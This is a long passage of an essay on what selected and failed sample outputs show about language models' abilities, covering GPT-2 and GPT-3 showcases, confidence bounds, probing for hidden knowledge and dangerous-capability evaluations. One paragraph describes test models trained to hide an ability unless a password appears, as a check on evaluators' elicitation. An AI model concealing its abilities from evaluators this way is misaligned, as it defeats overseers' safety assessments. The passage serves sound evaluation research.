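Even if an output meets all four premises, whether the model has the ability depends on what an ability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between *simple* and *intentional* ability. Someone who rolled a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, because it happened. An intentional ability also requires some control over the result.

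In ordinary speech, people blur the difference between having been able to do something once and being able to do it in general. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. Afterwards we have to concede that the player was able to hit it on that throw. But if the player says "I can hit the bullseye" before the throw, that is a much stronger claim, that hitting it is within their control, and a fluke doesn't support it. Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, accepts that past success implies past ability but argues that there are counterexamples to the general rule that whoever succeeds can succeed. In the same way, if GPT-3 really wrote a poem, it follows that GPT-3 was able to write that poem, but people want to claim that GPT-3 can write poems like it, which is a claim about other draws and other prompts.

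Not everyone shares Boylan's intuition. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Ability, control, and chance* describes a machine that fires a dart in a random direction once a minute. Schwarz is somewhat tempted to say that the machine is able to hit the bullseye on its next throw, and suggests this may be because we see the random choice of direction as a kind of decision. Readers who feel the same about language models will find the positive half of the asymmetry almost trivially true, but a generator of random letters would then have the same ability.

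In the simplest version of a long-standing philosophical definition, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. This fails for a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses, since she surely had the ability to make it. The philosopher Romy Jaster avoids the problem by requiring that the person succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. That comes close to what sampling measures, but applying it to a language model requires a substitute for intention.

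Harding and Sharadin say that a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and a temperature, under which it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", but don't assume that the model has intentions. Their main test for trying is the one that exposed the false sums above. The output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording does.

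The account separates *competence*, which belongs to the model, from *performance*, which also depends on the circumstances. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. A man without this skill may get a perfect score if he has memorised every vase in the test, or if he merely sorts the worn vases from the well-preserved ones.

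This definition supports half of what Branwen wrote. One working prompt is enough, because the definition requires only that the model succeed under some set of conditions. But the model has to succeed reliably under those conditions, so a single good output doesn't suffice. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat single cherry-picked examples as weaker evidence than a series. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success on a test depends heavily on which examples are chosen and how the tester words the instructions, which is a practical reason for the same caution.

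One objection is that "reliably" has no fixed meaning. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts is unreliable by any ordinary standard, but it could be very useful with a proof checker. Harding and Sharadin reply that the threshold depends on the ability, and that for something like hate speech a single occurrence may be enough to cause concern. This is sensible, but two people can then agree on every measured success rate and still disagree about whether the model has the ability.

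The notion of trying is more problematic. Harding and Sharadin recommend that evaluators discard outputs that were not attempts at the task and count successes among the rest. An evaluator who wants the model to succeed could discard almost every failure this way. To guard against this, they ask the evaluator to fix a test of trying beforehand, and they warn that a result is weaker when few outputs survive. But they concede that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the right answer, so the second half of their test cannot be applied.

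Definitions of ability based on what a model would do if it tried also face an old counterexample from Keith Lehrer. A man with a pathological horror of red sweets would take one if he chose to, but he is incapable of choosing to. Similarly, a model whose training had eliminated every attempt at hate speech might produce it if it tried, yet most people would say that it no longer could. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action be "practically available" to the model, which they measure by how probable the model makes it, so the definition again depends on a rate.

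Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, starts from degrees. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, with the chance of success rising with the system's level and falling with the task's difficulty. In the simplest model of this kind, the chance is

1 / (1 + exp(d − a)),

where a is the level of ability and d the difficulty. A model whose level equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One whose level is three units lower succeeds about once in 21 attempts, so a single first-try success favours the abler model by more than ten to one. Given a hundred attempts, the weaker model has a 99% chance of at least one success, and the best sample hardly distinguishes the two. This account suits the generational claim better than a yes-or-no definition does, because a later model can raise the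 rate of something that an earlier one already did occasionally.

### What a disclosed sample proves

Suppose a demonstrator publishes the prompt, the settings, the number of outputs and the rule for choosing among them, and the chosen output is neither a copy nor a paraphrase of the prompt. If the outputs were drawn independently, at least one success in n attempts gives a lower bound on the model's success rate on that prompt. With 95% confidence, the rate is at least 1 − 0.95^(1/n), or about 5% divided by n. The bound is 0.1% for the best of fifty outputs and 5% for a first attempt, so even an unselected success is compatible with a model that fails nineteen times in twenty.

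Reporting how many of the fifty outputs were good is far more informative than showing one good sample. If thirty were good, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of good outputs is about 45% to 74%. These figures apply to only one prompt, and a claim about sonnets in general needs a range of prompts that weren't chosen for their results.

If the demonstrator doesn't say how many outputs the sample was chosen from, it establishes no strict minimum for the model's rate of coherent pages, but there is a rough one because a person can read only so many. Even someone who had read 10,000 outputs to find one coherent page would have shown, with 95% confidence, a rate above one in 200,000. That is about the rate Branwen's estimate allows for a good Markov chain. A sample picked by a person can therefore be fair evidence that a model is better than a Markov chain, even when the number of outputs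 is undisclosed, but it doesn't show whether the model's typical page is coherent. A machine can select from far more outputs, so even the rough minimum disappears.

If the selection rule is missing, a short correct answer may have been shown only because someone picked it using an answer key. A missing prompt may have contained the answer, in which case knowing how many samples were drawn would not help. The prompt and settings are the most useful things to ask for, because a reader who has them and access to the same model can draw new samples and measure how often it gives such an answer, without relying on a reported count.

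## What failed samples leave open

Critics of language models choose their samples too. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people posted its mistakes as well as its poems, and often concluded that it lacked common sense, couldn't do arithmetic, or didn't understand what it wrote. According to the negative half of the sampling asymmetry, bad samples can't establish that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail at a task for other reasons.

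### Other reasons for failure

A sample can fail because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of text should follow. A base model given only the question of how many eyes a horse has may continue it as a joke, since a joke can begin that way.

The sampling settings can also hide an ability. A contributor to *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that at temperature zero, GPT-3 may return the same wrong answer every time, even when other settings would almost always produce the right one. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer "six" a probability of 40%, and the right answers "8", "eight" and "It's eight" 20% each. At temperature zero the answer is always "six", although 60% of ordinary samples would be right. A high temperature can instead introduce random mistakes. If each of twenty tokens has a 90% chance of being acceptable, only about 12% of the answers will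 be free of mistakes.

Text encoding is a less obvious cause of failure. GPT-3 receives numbers as tokens instead of single digits, and a long number may split into uneven pieces, so the digits to be added don't line up. Early users found that GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when they put commas in large numbers.

Finally, a model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many steps may require more than it can do if it has to answer at once. If it writes out the steps, it can use each one to produce the next. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues tested this approach, *step-by-step prompting*, on some of the hardest tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One task, Web of Lies, asks whether a person is telling the truth, given a chain of statements about who lies. With ordinary examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM models scored about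 50% at every size, about the same as guessing. When the examples showed the reasoning, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to almost 100%.

The flat results showed only that the models failed when they had to answer immediately, not that larger models would do no better. The smallest model still performed at chance with the new prompt, so the prompt alone didn't explain the improvement.

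### Nonsense questions

Kevin Lacker, an early tester, asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has and how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It answered one eye and two rainbows. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then added an introduction to the prompt, describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also included two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to the nonsense questions.

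Arram Sabeti, another early user, tested the idea more widely in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), using more examples in the prompt and a temperature of zero. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones it had no way of answering, such as a request for someone's email password.

The figure of 29 includes a question that GPT-3 answered only after Sabeti changed the examples during the test. GPT-3 had at first rejected the question, which asked how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both example questions beginning with "how" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a proper answer. GPT-3 also rejected six of eight sensible questions that Sabeti had written to resemble the nonsense examples, such as how to spackle a wall, and Sabeti left these out of the total. GPT-3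 was apparently rejecting questions partly because their wording resembled that of the nonsense examples.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts of this kind made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He wrote a prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know", tried about 25 questions and published all the results. GPT-3 treated it as nonsense to ask whether there are as many muses as planets, or whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave seven definite answers, five of them right. Davis concluded that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably.

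These results are better evidence than a few chosen successes, because nobody picked the questions after seeing the answers. But Davis wrote odd questions on purpose, so they don't show how often GPT-3 would reject the questions people normally ask.

Davis was responding to a forum post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, whose readers found that the settings affected the answers there too. One reader's GPT-3 dismissed a question about President Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. A second reader reran the question several times and got "yo be real" once and a different set of names on each of the other runs. When the second reader switched to OpenAI's "best of" setting, which kept the likeliest of twenty completions, most of the remaining bad answers became statements that no record existed. But GPT-3 then dismissed the question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, which it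 had answered correctly for the first reader.

Another commenter on the post argued that the new prompt had made the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare, so anyone who isn't expecting one needs strong evidence to conclude that a question is nonsense. The commenter guessed that GPT-3 started from a probability of about 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it. To raise that probability to 80% without the announcement, the wording would have to be about 40,000 times as likely in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. With the announcement, it would only have to be 8 times as likely, and a crude cue, such as words from unrelated subjects appearing together, might be enough.

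Others in the discussion replied that GPT-3 was only continuing a transcript in which every question gets an answer, so its silly replies didn't show whether it could recognise nonsense. Both sides have a point, but about different abilities. GPT-3 could often spot nonsense when the prompt told it to expect some. Lacker had tested whether it would do so without a warning, and the later successes don't show that it would.

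### Failures found through AI Dungeon

Davis had already been in another dispute about GPT-3. In 2020, he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, wrote the beginnings of short stories that required common sense to continue. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so they tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of it, and discarded the ones the game handled well. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the rest on GPT-3 itself. Branwen later wrote that GPT-3 had solved half of these AI Dungeon failures, and cited this as a warning against using the game to judge the model.

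The published record roughly supports the figure of one half. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 runs, of which they graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The runs cover fewer than 157 separate problems, because Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once at settings he preferred, and some prompts are near-duplicates. Marcus and Davis call the totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult and kept no record of those that AI Dungeon passed.

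A system that passed each prompt half the time would also pass about half of its own earlier failures on a second try, because many of those prompts would have failed through one unlucky draw. One blogger overlooked this randomness in arguing that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had been the same system, every run would have failed. The 45% success rate on the retest is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 was better than AI Dungeon, but good evidence that a single failure in AI Dungeon was a poor reason to call a problem beyond GPT-3.

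The settings could change whether GPT-3 continued a story sensibly. When a dining table was wider than the doorway, GPT-3 at temperature zero suggested removing the door and then sawing it in half. At Summers-Stay's settings, it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. In a story where someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 at temperature zero sensibly continued that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, but at Summers-Stay's settings it drifted into an account of the Cremation Association of North America.

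*GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), in which Marcus and Davis presented their findings, printed six failures, including the sawn door and the cremation association. It linked to the full list, but the article itself did not mention that both of these prompts had succeeded at another setting. The six samples were curated, as a showcase of poems would be, but they were chosen because they were bad.

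Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to answer that a different prompt would have worked, and they gave an example. GPT-3 had continued a story about drinking cranberry juice mixed with a little grape juice with the words "You are now dead." When they rewrote the prompt as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, it chose the safe one. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is a serious objection to relying on GPT-3, because a user who must already know the answer to recognise a good prompt gains little from asking. But it doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the information. The rewritten prompt is only weak evidence that GPT-3 had it, since a guess would be right half the time.

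Old failures are also hard to recheck because a company can change the model without changing the product's name. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes rerunning earlier prompts, including one from Marcus and Davis, and getting different answers.

### What repeated failure can rule out

Failed samples alone can never settle whether any prompt works, which was Branwen's question. A claim that a model can't do something becomes testable when it specifies which prompts and settings it covers and what success rate would refute it.

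For one prompt and one group of settings, we can calculate how much the failures rule out. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

At 95% confidence, a single failed sample is compatible with any success rate up to 95%, so one posted blunder is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If every sample fails, the upper limit drops to about 26% after ten samples, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000.

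A success rate below 0.3% may still matter if many people use the model. At a rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail, but 10,000 will almost certainly include a success. A tester would need about three million consecutive failures to lower the limit to one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, so 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero count as only one observation.

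Testing randomly chosen prompts can show that the average prompt rarely works, but it can't rule out a few that work reliably. Suppose a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from a very large collection, tries each once, and sees only failures. The average success rate over the whole collection is then below 0.3%, with the same confidence. But if one prompt in a thousand worked every time, the tester would still have a 37% chance of missing all of them. Someone who found one could use it repeatedly.

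If a skilled tester searches for a prompt that elicits an ability and fails, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose we initially give the model a 50% chance of having the ability, and a skilled tester would find a working prompt in 80% of cases where it exists. After one failed search, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 17%. After a second, independent search fails, it falls to about 4%. But the 80% is usually a guess, and two testers who try the same tricks aren't independent.

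### Knowledge that sampling doesn't reach

A model may have the information it needs even if it fails a thousand times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that language models contain but don't express. They tested three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, and another language model marked them against the correct answer.

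To measure the model's knowledge, the researchers paired every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. Some scores came from the model's visible behaviour, such as its probability of producing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Others came from a *probe*, a simple classifier they trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the numbers the model computes internally while processing them.

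One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which gave eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to rank. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them got only three pairs right, because Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first. That answer hadn't appeared in 1,000 samples, although the less precise "Volvo" had.

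Across all the questions, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on visible behaviour. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, the probe scored it higher than every wrong answer on 9% of the questions, even though none of the model's samples contained it.

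When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding correct answers missing from those samples raised it to 32.0%. A selector with the answer key could reach 44.3% from the samples alone, but Gekhman and colleagues note that some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

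Some of the gap may come from the design of the experiment. The probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while the scores it was compared with involved no such training. It is also easier to rank the right answer first when there are few wrong ones. A random ranking would do this one time in five with four wrong candidates, but less than 2% of the time with fifty. The researchers used only one wording of each question, and another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. They also tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

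Still, the experiment shows why it is risky to conclude from failed samples that a model lacks the relevant information. A thousand wrong answers are strong evidence that a model will rarely give the right one when asked in the same way, but weak evidence that its parameters contain no information about it. A user who wants an answer cares mainly about how often the model gives the right one, since the probe can identify a right answer only after someone has supplied it. Whether the parameters contain the information matters more to someone predicting what the model could do with better elicitation, which might make that information usable.

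### Declaring a dangerous ability absent

An evaluator deciding whether a model could help to build a weapon needs an answer before the developer releases the model, and can't wait for a better prompt as someone collecting poems can. Evaluators can learn more from a model's failures by putting serious effort into elicitation, training the model on the task, and allowing a margin for what they have missed.

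Testers should put in as much effort as a determined user could. If such a user could give the model a web browser, run it 1,000 times and check the results automatically, one attempt without tools is a poor test. It also helps to read the failed attempts, because a run that ended when the model refused or misformatted a command is little evidence about whether it could have done the task.

Evaluators can test their methods on a model known to have a hidden ability, such as one trained to show it only when the prompt contains a password. If testers who don't know the password find the ability in eight of ten such models, the 80% in the earlier calculation has some support. But an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has thought to ask for.

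*Fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on examples of a task, can overcome refusals and misunderstandings that better prompts don't. A failure that persists after competent fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure with prompts alone. A success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. For example, it would be strange to conclude from Codex's results that the GPT model tested beside it could already program. Whether training taught or revealed the ability matters less for safety if the people an evaluator is worried about could do the same training, as they could with a model whose parameters are public.

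With a safety margin, evaluators treat a model as possibly dangerous before its score reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of tasks, and better elicitation has raised the scores of earlier models by up to 20 percentage points. Evaluators would then treat any score above 40% as a warning.

A margin based on earlier models may be too small for a new one. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap between internal and expressed knowledge that was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, although the models were similar in size. New elicitation methods can also appear after an evaluation has ended. Step-by-step prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score on Web of Lies by about 50 points, far more than a 20-point margin would cover. Evaluators who report that an ability is absent should therefore say when and how hard they looked, and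 test again when elicitation methods improve.

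## The GPT-2 and GPT-3 showcases against what later models wrote unselected

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. Outsiders therefore knew the full model mainly through samples OpenAI had chosen. The most famous one continues a two-sentence prompt about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 turned the prompt into a news report that quotes a biologist named Jorge Pérez several times and offers a theory about where the unicorns came from.

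### How OpenAI chose the GPT-2 samples

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented eight samples. Beside each one, OpenAI gave the number of tries behind it.

| Subject of the prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material from a train | 1 |
| GPT-2 itself | 1 |
| A battle with orcs from *The Lord of the Rings* | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Causes of the American Civil War | 5 |
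| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| A speech by John F. Kennedy, revived as a robot | 25 |
| An argument against recycling | 25 |

OpenAI drew 70 outputs to get these eight, or about nine for each one shown. The labels don't make the selection rule clear. "Second try" suggests that somebody stopped at the first acceptable output, while the unicorn story was picked from ten. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten outputs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

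The number of tries also doesn't account for how OpenAI chose the prompts. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" because it had picked the samples by hand, but said it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". It didn't say how many prompts it had tried, which matters most for the three first-try samples. If GPT-2 succeeds half the time, someone who runs six prompts once each can expect three first-try successes and show only those.

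OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable half the time, but only on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. The table fits this description, since the Cyrus and Tolkien samples took one or two tries and the robot Kennedy sample took 25. VentureBeat left out the limit on topics when it reported that the models wrote coherent text on the first go "about half of the time".

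Even the chosen samples have obvious mistakes. The unicorns have four horns. Pérez's party is on foot, but they see the herd from the air while standing close enough to touch it. A reader pointed this out in a forum discussion of *Better language models and their implications*, and added that the samples were impressive in short stretches but not as whole documents. In the battle with the orcs, Gimli, who is a dwarf, reassures a dwarf that he is in good hands. The Kennedy speech breaks off after two paragraphs, and a report follows in which scientists rebuild his brain from a sample taken near his upper chest. OpenAI must therefore have used "reasonable" to mean fluent text that stayed roughly on its subject, even if it contradicted itself.

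OpenAI also published unselected text. Readers in the forum discussion found 500 random samples on GitHub, and OpenAI's researchers had GPT-2 continue randomly chosen web pages and printed the results. GPT-2 continued a page about soldiers in the American Civil War by describing a captain who was born in 1829, "during the Revolution", and joined his father in the army in 1836, at about age seven. Six continuations of a page about a mint chocolate cake mostly stuck to baking, but one switched to a greeting card with kittens on it.

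These errors resemble the ones in the unicorn story, which suggests that OpenAI's selection improved the samples less than a sceptic might expect. But the comparison favours the unselected text, because the web pages gave GPT-2 several hundred words to imitate, while the unicorn prompt gave it only two sentences on a subject newspapers don't cover. The researchers found that quality was generally lower on such unusual prompts.

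In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 GPT-2 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting. Readers could now compare the showcase with the model's ordinary output, although the unicorn story remained far better known.

### The GPT-3 demonstrations of 2020

OpenAI gave invited testers access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, and users then did most of the selecting. Gwern Branwen published GPT-3's poems, Harry Potter parodies, a mock dictionary of science modelled on Ambrose Bierce's *The Devil's Dictionary*, and new verses for the poetry-writing machine in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Sharif Shameem, a developer, showed GPT-3 writing code for web pages from plain descriptions, such as one of five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10. Arram Sabeti's examples included songs, press releases, guitar tabs and technical manuals.

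Their disclosures varied. In *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*, Sabeti said he had picked the best of a few tries for about two thirds of the examples. If "a few" means three, perfect selection would raise average quality by about 0.85 standard deviations, a little over half the gain from picking the best of ten. Branwen reported that Shameem's web code often worked or needed only minor fixes, but gave no success rate. Many people who posted demonstrations on social media did not show the prompt.

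The philosopher Raphaël Millière was more open than most about how he selected his samples. He used AI Dungeon to produce a text in which GPT-3 discusses itself, and Synced (2020) quoted him as saying that he had selected "at two levels". Some sentences within each response weren't GPT-3's first attempt, and he shared only the two most interesting responses. Like a Loom user, he was choosing a path through a tree of continuations, so the number of finished responses greatly understates the selection. Millière still found the results remarkable, but said that a serious assessment would need many trials per task and no cherry-picking.

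Less flattering samples also circulated. In New Savanna's *GPT-3 writes two sonnets, sorta'* (2020), GPT-3 was given the first two lines of a sonnet by the poet Marcus Christian. It added six unrhymed lines and stopped, leaving the poem at eight lines instead of a sonnet's fourteen.

The best evidence of what GPT-3 wrote without selection comes from Sabeti's *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He invented a title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, and placed four different introductions above them. One described an award-winning short story and another a story from a fan-fiction website. He printed the first five story openings that GPT-3 wrote for each. He needed 24 tries to get these twenty because four outputs weren't stories, including one that was a copyright notice.

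Most of the twenty openings hold a single scene together for a paragraph. In one, a police officer on a quiet night watches ragged children run at his car from every direction. Others go wrong, as when a swarm of locusts turns into a flock of birds and flies towards Earth, or a narrator places an event "one hour after two hours before sunset". As Sabeti had predicted, the award-winning prompt produced more polished sentences and the fan-fiction prompt produced more spelling mistakes, although he judged this himself and knew which prompt each story came from.

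These openings support the generational claim for short fiction. GPT-3's ordinary paragraph is at least as coherent as most paragraphs in the samples OpenAI picked for GPT-2. But the unicorn story had to stay coherent for about 300 words, and Sabeti cut his openings short. Horror stories about things that crawl out of the ground are also an easier test than a news report about nuclear theft, because a strange detail in them can look deliberate.

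### How many poems Branwen had to read

Branwen typically read a few hundred poems from the smallest GPT-2 to find a good one, and 50 to 100 from the largest. With GPT-3, once the prompt was right, it took about five, or perhaps only three.

If poem quality follows a bell curve, each ratio implies how far the model's average falls below the threshold for a good poem. If one poem in 75 is good, for instance, the average is 2.2 standard deviations below the threshold.

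| Model | Poems read to find one worth showing | Distance from the average poem up to the bar (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | about 300 | 2.7 |
| Largest GPT-2 | 50 to 100 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| GPT-3 | 3 to 5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

From the largest GPT-2 to GPT-3, the average rose by 1.2 to 1.9 standard deviations. The middle of that range, about 1.5, is the rise a new model needs for its typical poem to match the best of ten by the old one. So on Branwen's figures, the generational claim held from GPT-2 to GPT-3 for a best of ten, but not for the poems Branwen had shown, which were the best of 50 to 100.

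This failure doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve. The typical poem meets the standard only if at least half of all poems do, and between a fifth and a third of GPT-3's did. Another improvement of the same size would have brought about 80% of poems up to the standard.

The estimate of 1.5 is less reliable. It depends on both models' poems varying equally in quality, and on one judge, who wrote the prompts and was delighted with GPT-3. No one can recount the rejected poems, because Branwen didn't keep a full set. OpenAI's test interface failed so often that generating a hundred completions per prompt was impractical.

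Branwen's standards may also have changed between the two models. If the bar was half a standard deviation higher for GPT-3, the true improvement was about 2.0 standard deviations, and 43% of GPT-3's poems would have met the bar used for GPT-2. If it was half a standard deviation lower, the improvement was only about 1.0, and 12% would have met it. There is a hint that the bar was higher, because Branwen wrote that matching the GPT-3 collection with GPT-2 would take months of reading and probably some secret editing. At one keeper in 75, finding a hundred poems would mean reading 7,500, which at a minute each is about 125 hours, or three weeks of full-time work. Since Branwen expected it to take months, he apparently thought that many of the GPT-3 pieces were better than an ordinary GPT-2 keeper.

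Branwen had also fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, while GPT-3 had only a prompt. This favours GPT-2 and hides some of the difference between the base models. On the other hand, the ratio for GPT-3 excludes everything Branwen read while adjusting the prompt. Branwen also made heavy use of the "best of" setting, which keeps only the most likely completion, so GPT-3 may have written several poems for each one that Branwen read. It isn't clear that the setting helped.

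A second estimate comes from a developer who had built popular software for generating text with GPT-2. In July 2020, he judged 30% to 40% of GPT-3's imitations of his tweets usable as comedy, compared with 5% to 10% for GPT-2. The same conversion gives an improvement of about one standard deviation, which is similar to the first estimate even though the judge and the kind of text were different and the standard was lower. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, but its typical joke still wasn't good enough to use. The developer noted that a 60% to 70% failure rate would be unacceptable in a commercial product.

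### The demonstrated skills in 2025 and 2026

Web code shows the clearest improvement, and the typical output of later models has passed the curated samples of 2020. A skilled programmer would need perhaps five minutes to write Shameem's page with five buttons. The logistic curve through METR's two published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, gives a 91% chance of completing a five-minute task in one attempt. That average includes tasks much more awkward than drawing buttons. By 2026, people routinely ask coding assistants for whole working applications.

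Parody has improved in a different way. When Branwen asked GPT-3 to summarise Harry Potter in the style of Ernest Hemingway, it could produce a dozen foul-mouthed reviews of twentieth-century literature, or a summary in Chinese. Current assistants almost always attempt the parody requested, because post-training has taught them to follow instructions. Much of the screening in 2020 consisted of discarding outputs that weren't parodies, which is no longer necessary. But how often a model attempts a parody doesn't show whether the average one is now as funny as Branwen's favourites.

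Poetry is the most doubtful case. An assistant asked for a sonnet in 2026 will nearly always write fourteen rhyming lines on the requested subject, which GPT-3 failed to do for New Savanna. By that standard, the assistant's first attempt beats many selected samples from 2020. But Branwen chose poems for wit and surprise, and post-training tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so the typical poem may have become more competent without matching the best of the old ones. Branwen's ratios can't settle this, because it requires controlled studies in which readers compare the two without knowing which is which.

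### Scott Alexander's retest of old failures

Another way to compare generations is to give a later model prompts that an earlier one failed. In January 2020, Gary Marcus published prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. When told that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. By his count, the model got between five and seven right. It said there were three trophies. It also said that drinking bottles of hydrochloric acid would probably kill you, whereas GPT-2 had said only that you would get sick of it.

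Alexander used Marcus's exact wording. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's published examples, and found no sign that it had. The range is five to seven because he considered two answers debatable. The model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Marcus had counted the same answer from GPT-2 as a mistake, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander replied that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so a person who mentions fluency probably means another language. When his prompt was instead about the first language of someone who grew up there, the model answered "English".

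Marcus had chosen prompts that GPT-2 failed, so GPT-2 would probably have passed some of them on a second run. Alexander didn't rerun it, so his retest has no baseline. Luck alone is unlikely to explain his result, though, because if GPT-2 had a 20% chance on each prompt, it would get five or more of the nine right only about 2% of the time.

Alexander then tried the six GPT-3 failures that Marcus and Ernest Davis had published in MIT Technology Review, and gave the newer model four and a half points. This score is weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because two of the four clear successes were the dining table and the lemonade, which the original GPT-3 had already handled sensibly at another setting. The newer model may simply succeed more often on those two prompts.

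Alexander credited the improvement mainly to size, as his full title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, suggests. But by 2022 OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which makes a model treat Marcus's prompts more like questions. The retest can't separate the two causes. Alexander also said that the results didn't prove Marcus wrong about intelligence. A chatbot can stop making every mistake a critic has published and still lack whatever the critic had in mind. He argued more narrowly that the failures Marcus had cited as evidence kept disappearing within a year or two.

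### A forecast that larger models would disappoint

The blogger nostalgebraist agreed that larger models would do better on such prompts but drew the opposite lesson. A heavy user of GPT-2, nostalgebraist (2020) wrote just after GPT-3 was announced that it was "just a bigger GPT-2". *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) developed this into a forecast. It argued that greater size mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already show, making those abilities more dependable and easier to bring out. Future models would therefore automate routine language work and matter a great deal, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would more easily produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, as GPT-2's text often did, but this would achieve little.

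This forecast includes something like the generational claim and adds a limit to it. It predicts that a model's successors will succeed more often at anything the model sometimes does well, but that their success rate, p, will stay at zero for anything it never does well.

The argument for the ceiling was about measurement. When a larger model does better with a given prompt, it may have become better at the task or only better at identifying the task from the prompt. People tend to credit all of the improvement to the first cause. To separate the two, nostalgebraist recommended training the model directly on the task. OpenAI had compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, with fine-tuned versions of BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller. On most tasks the two did about equally well. nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed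 or its extra size had added very little.

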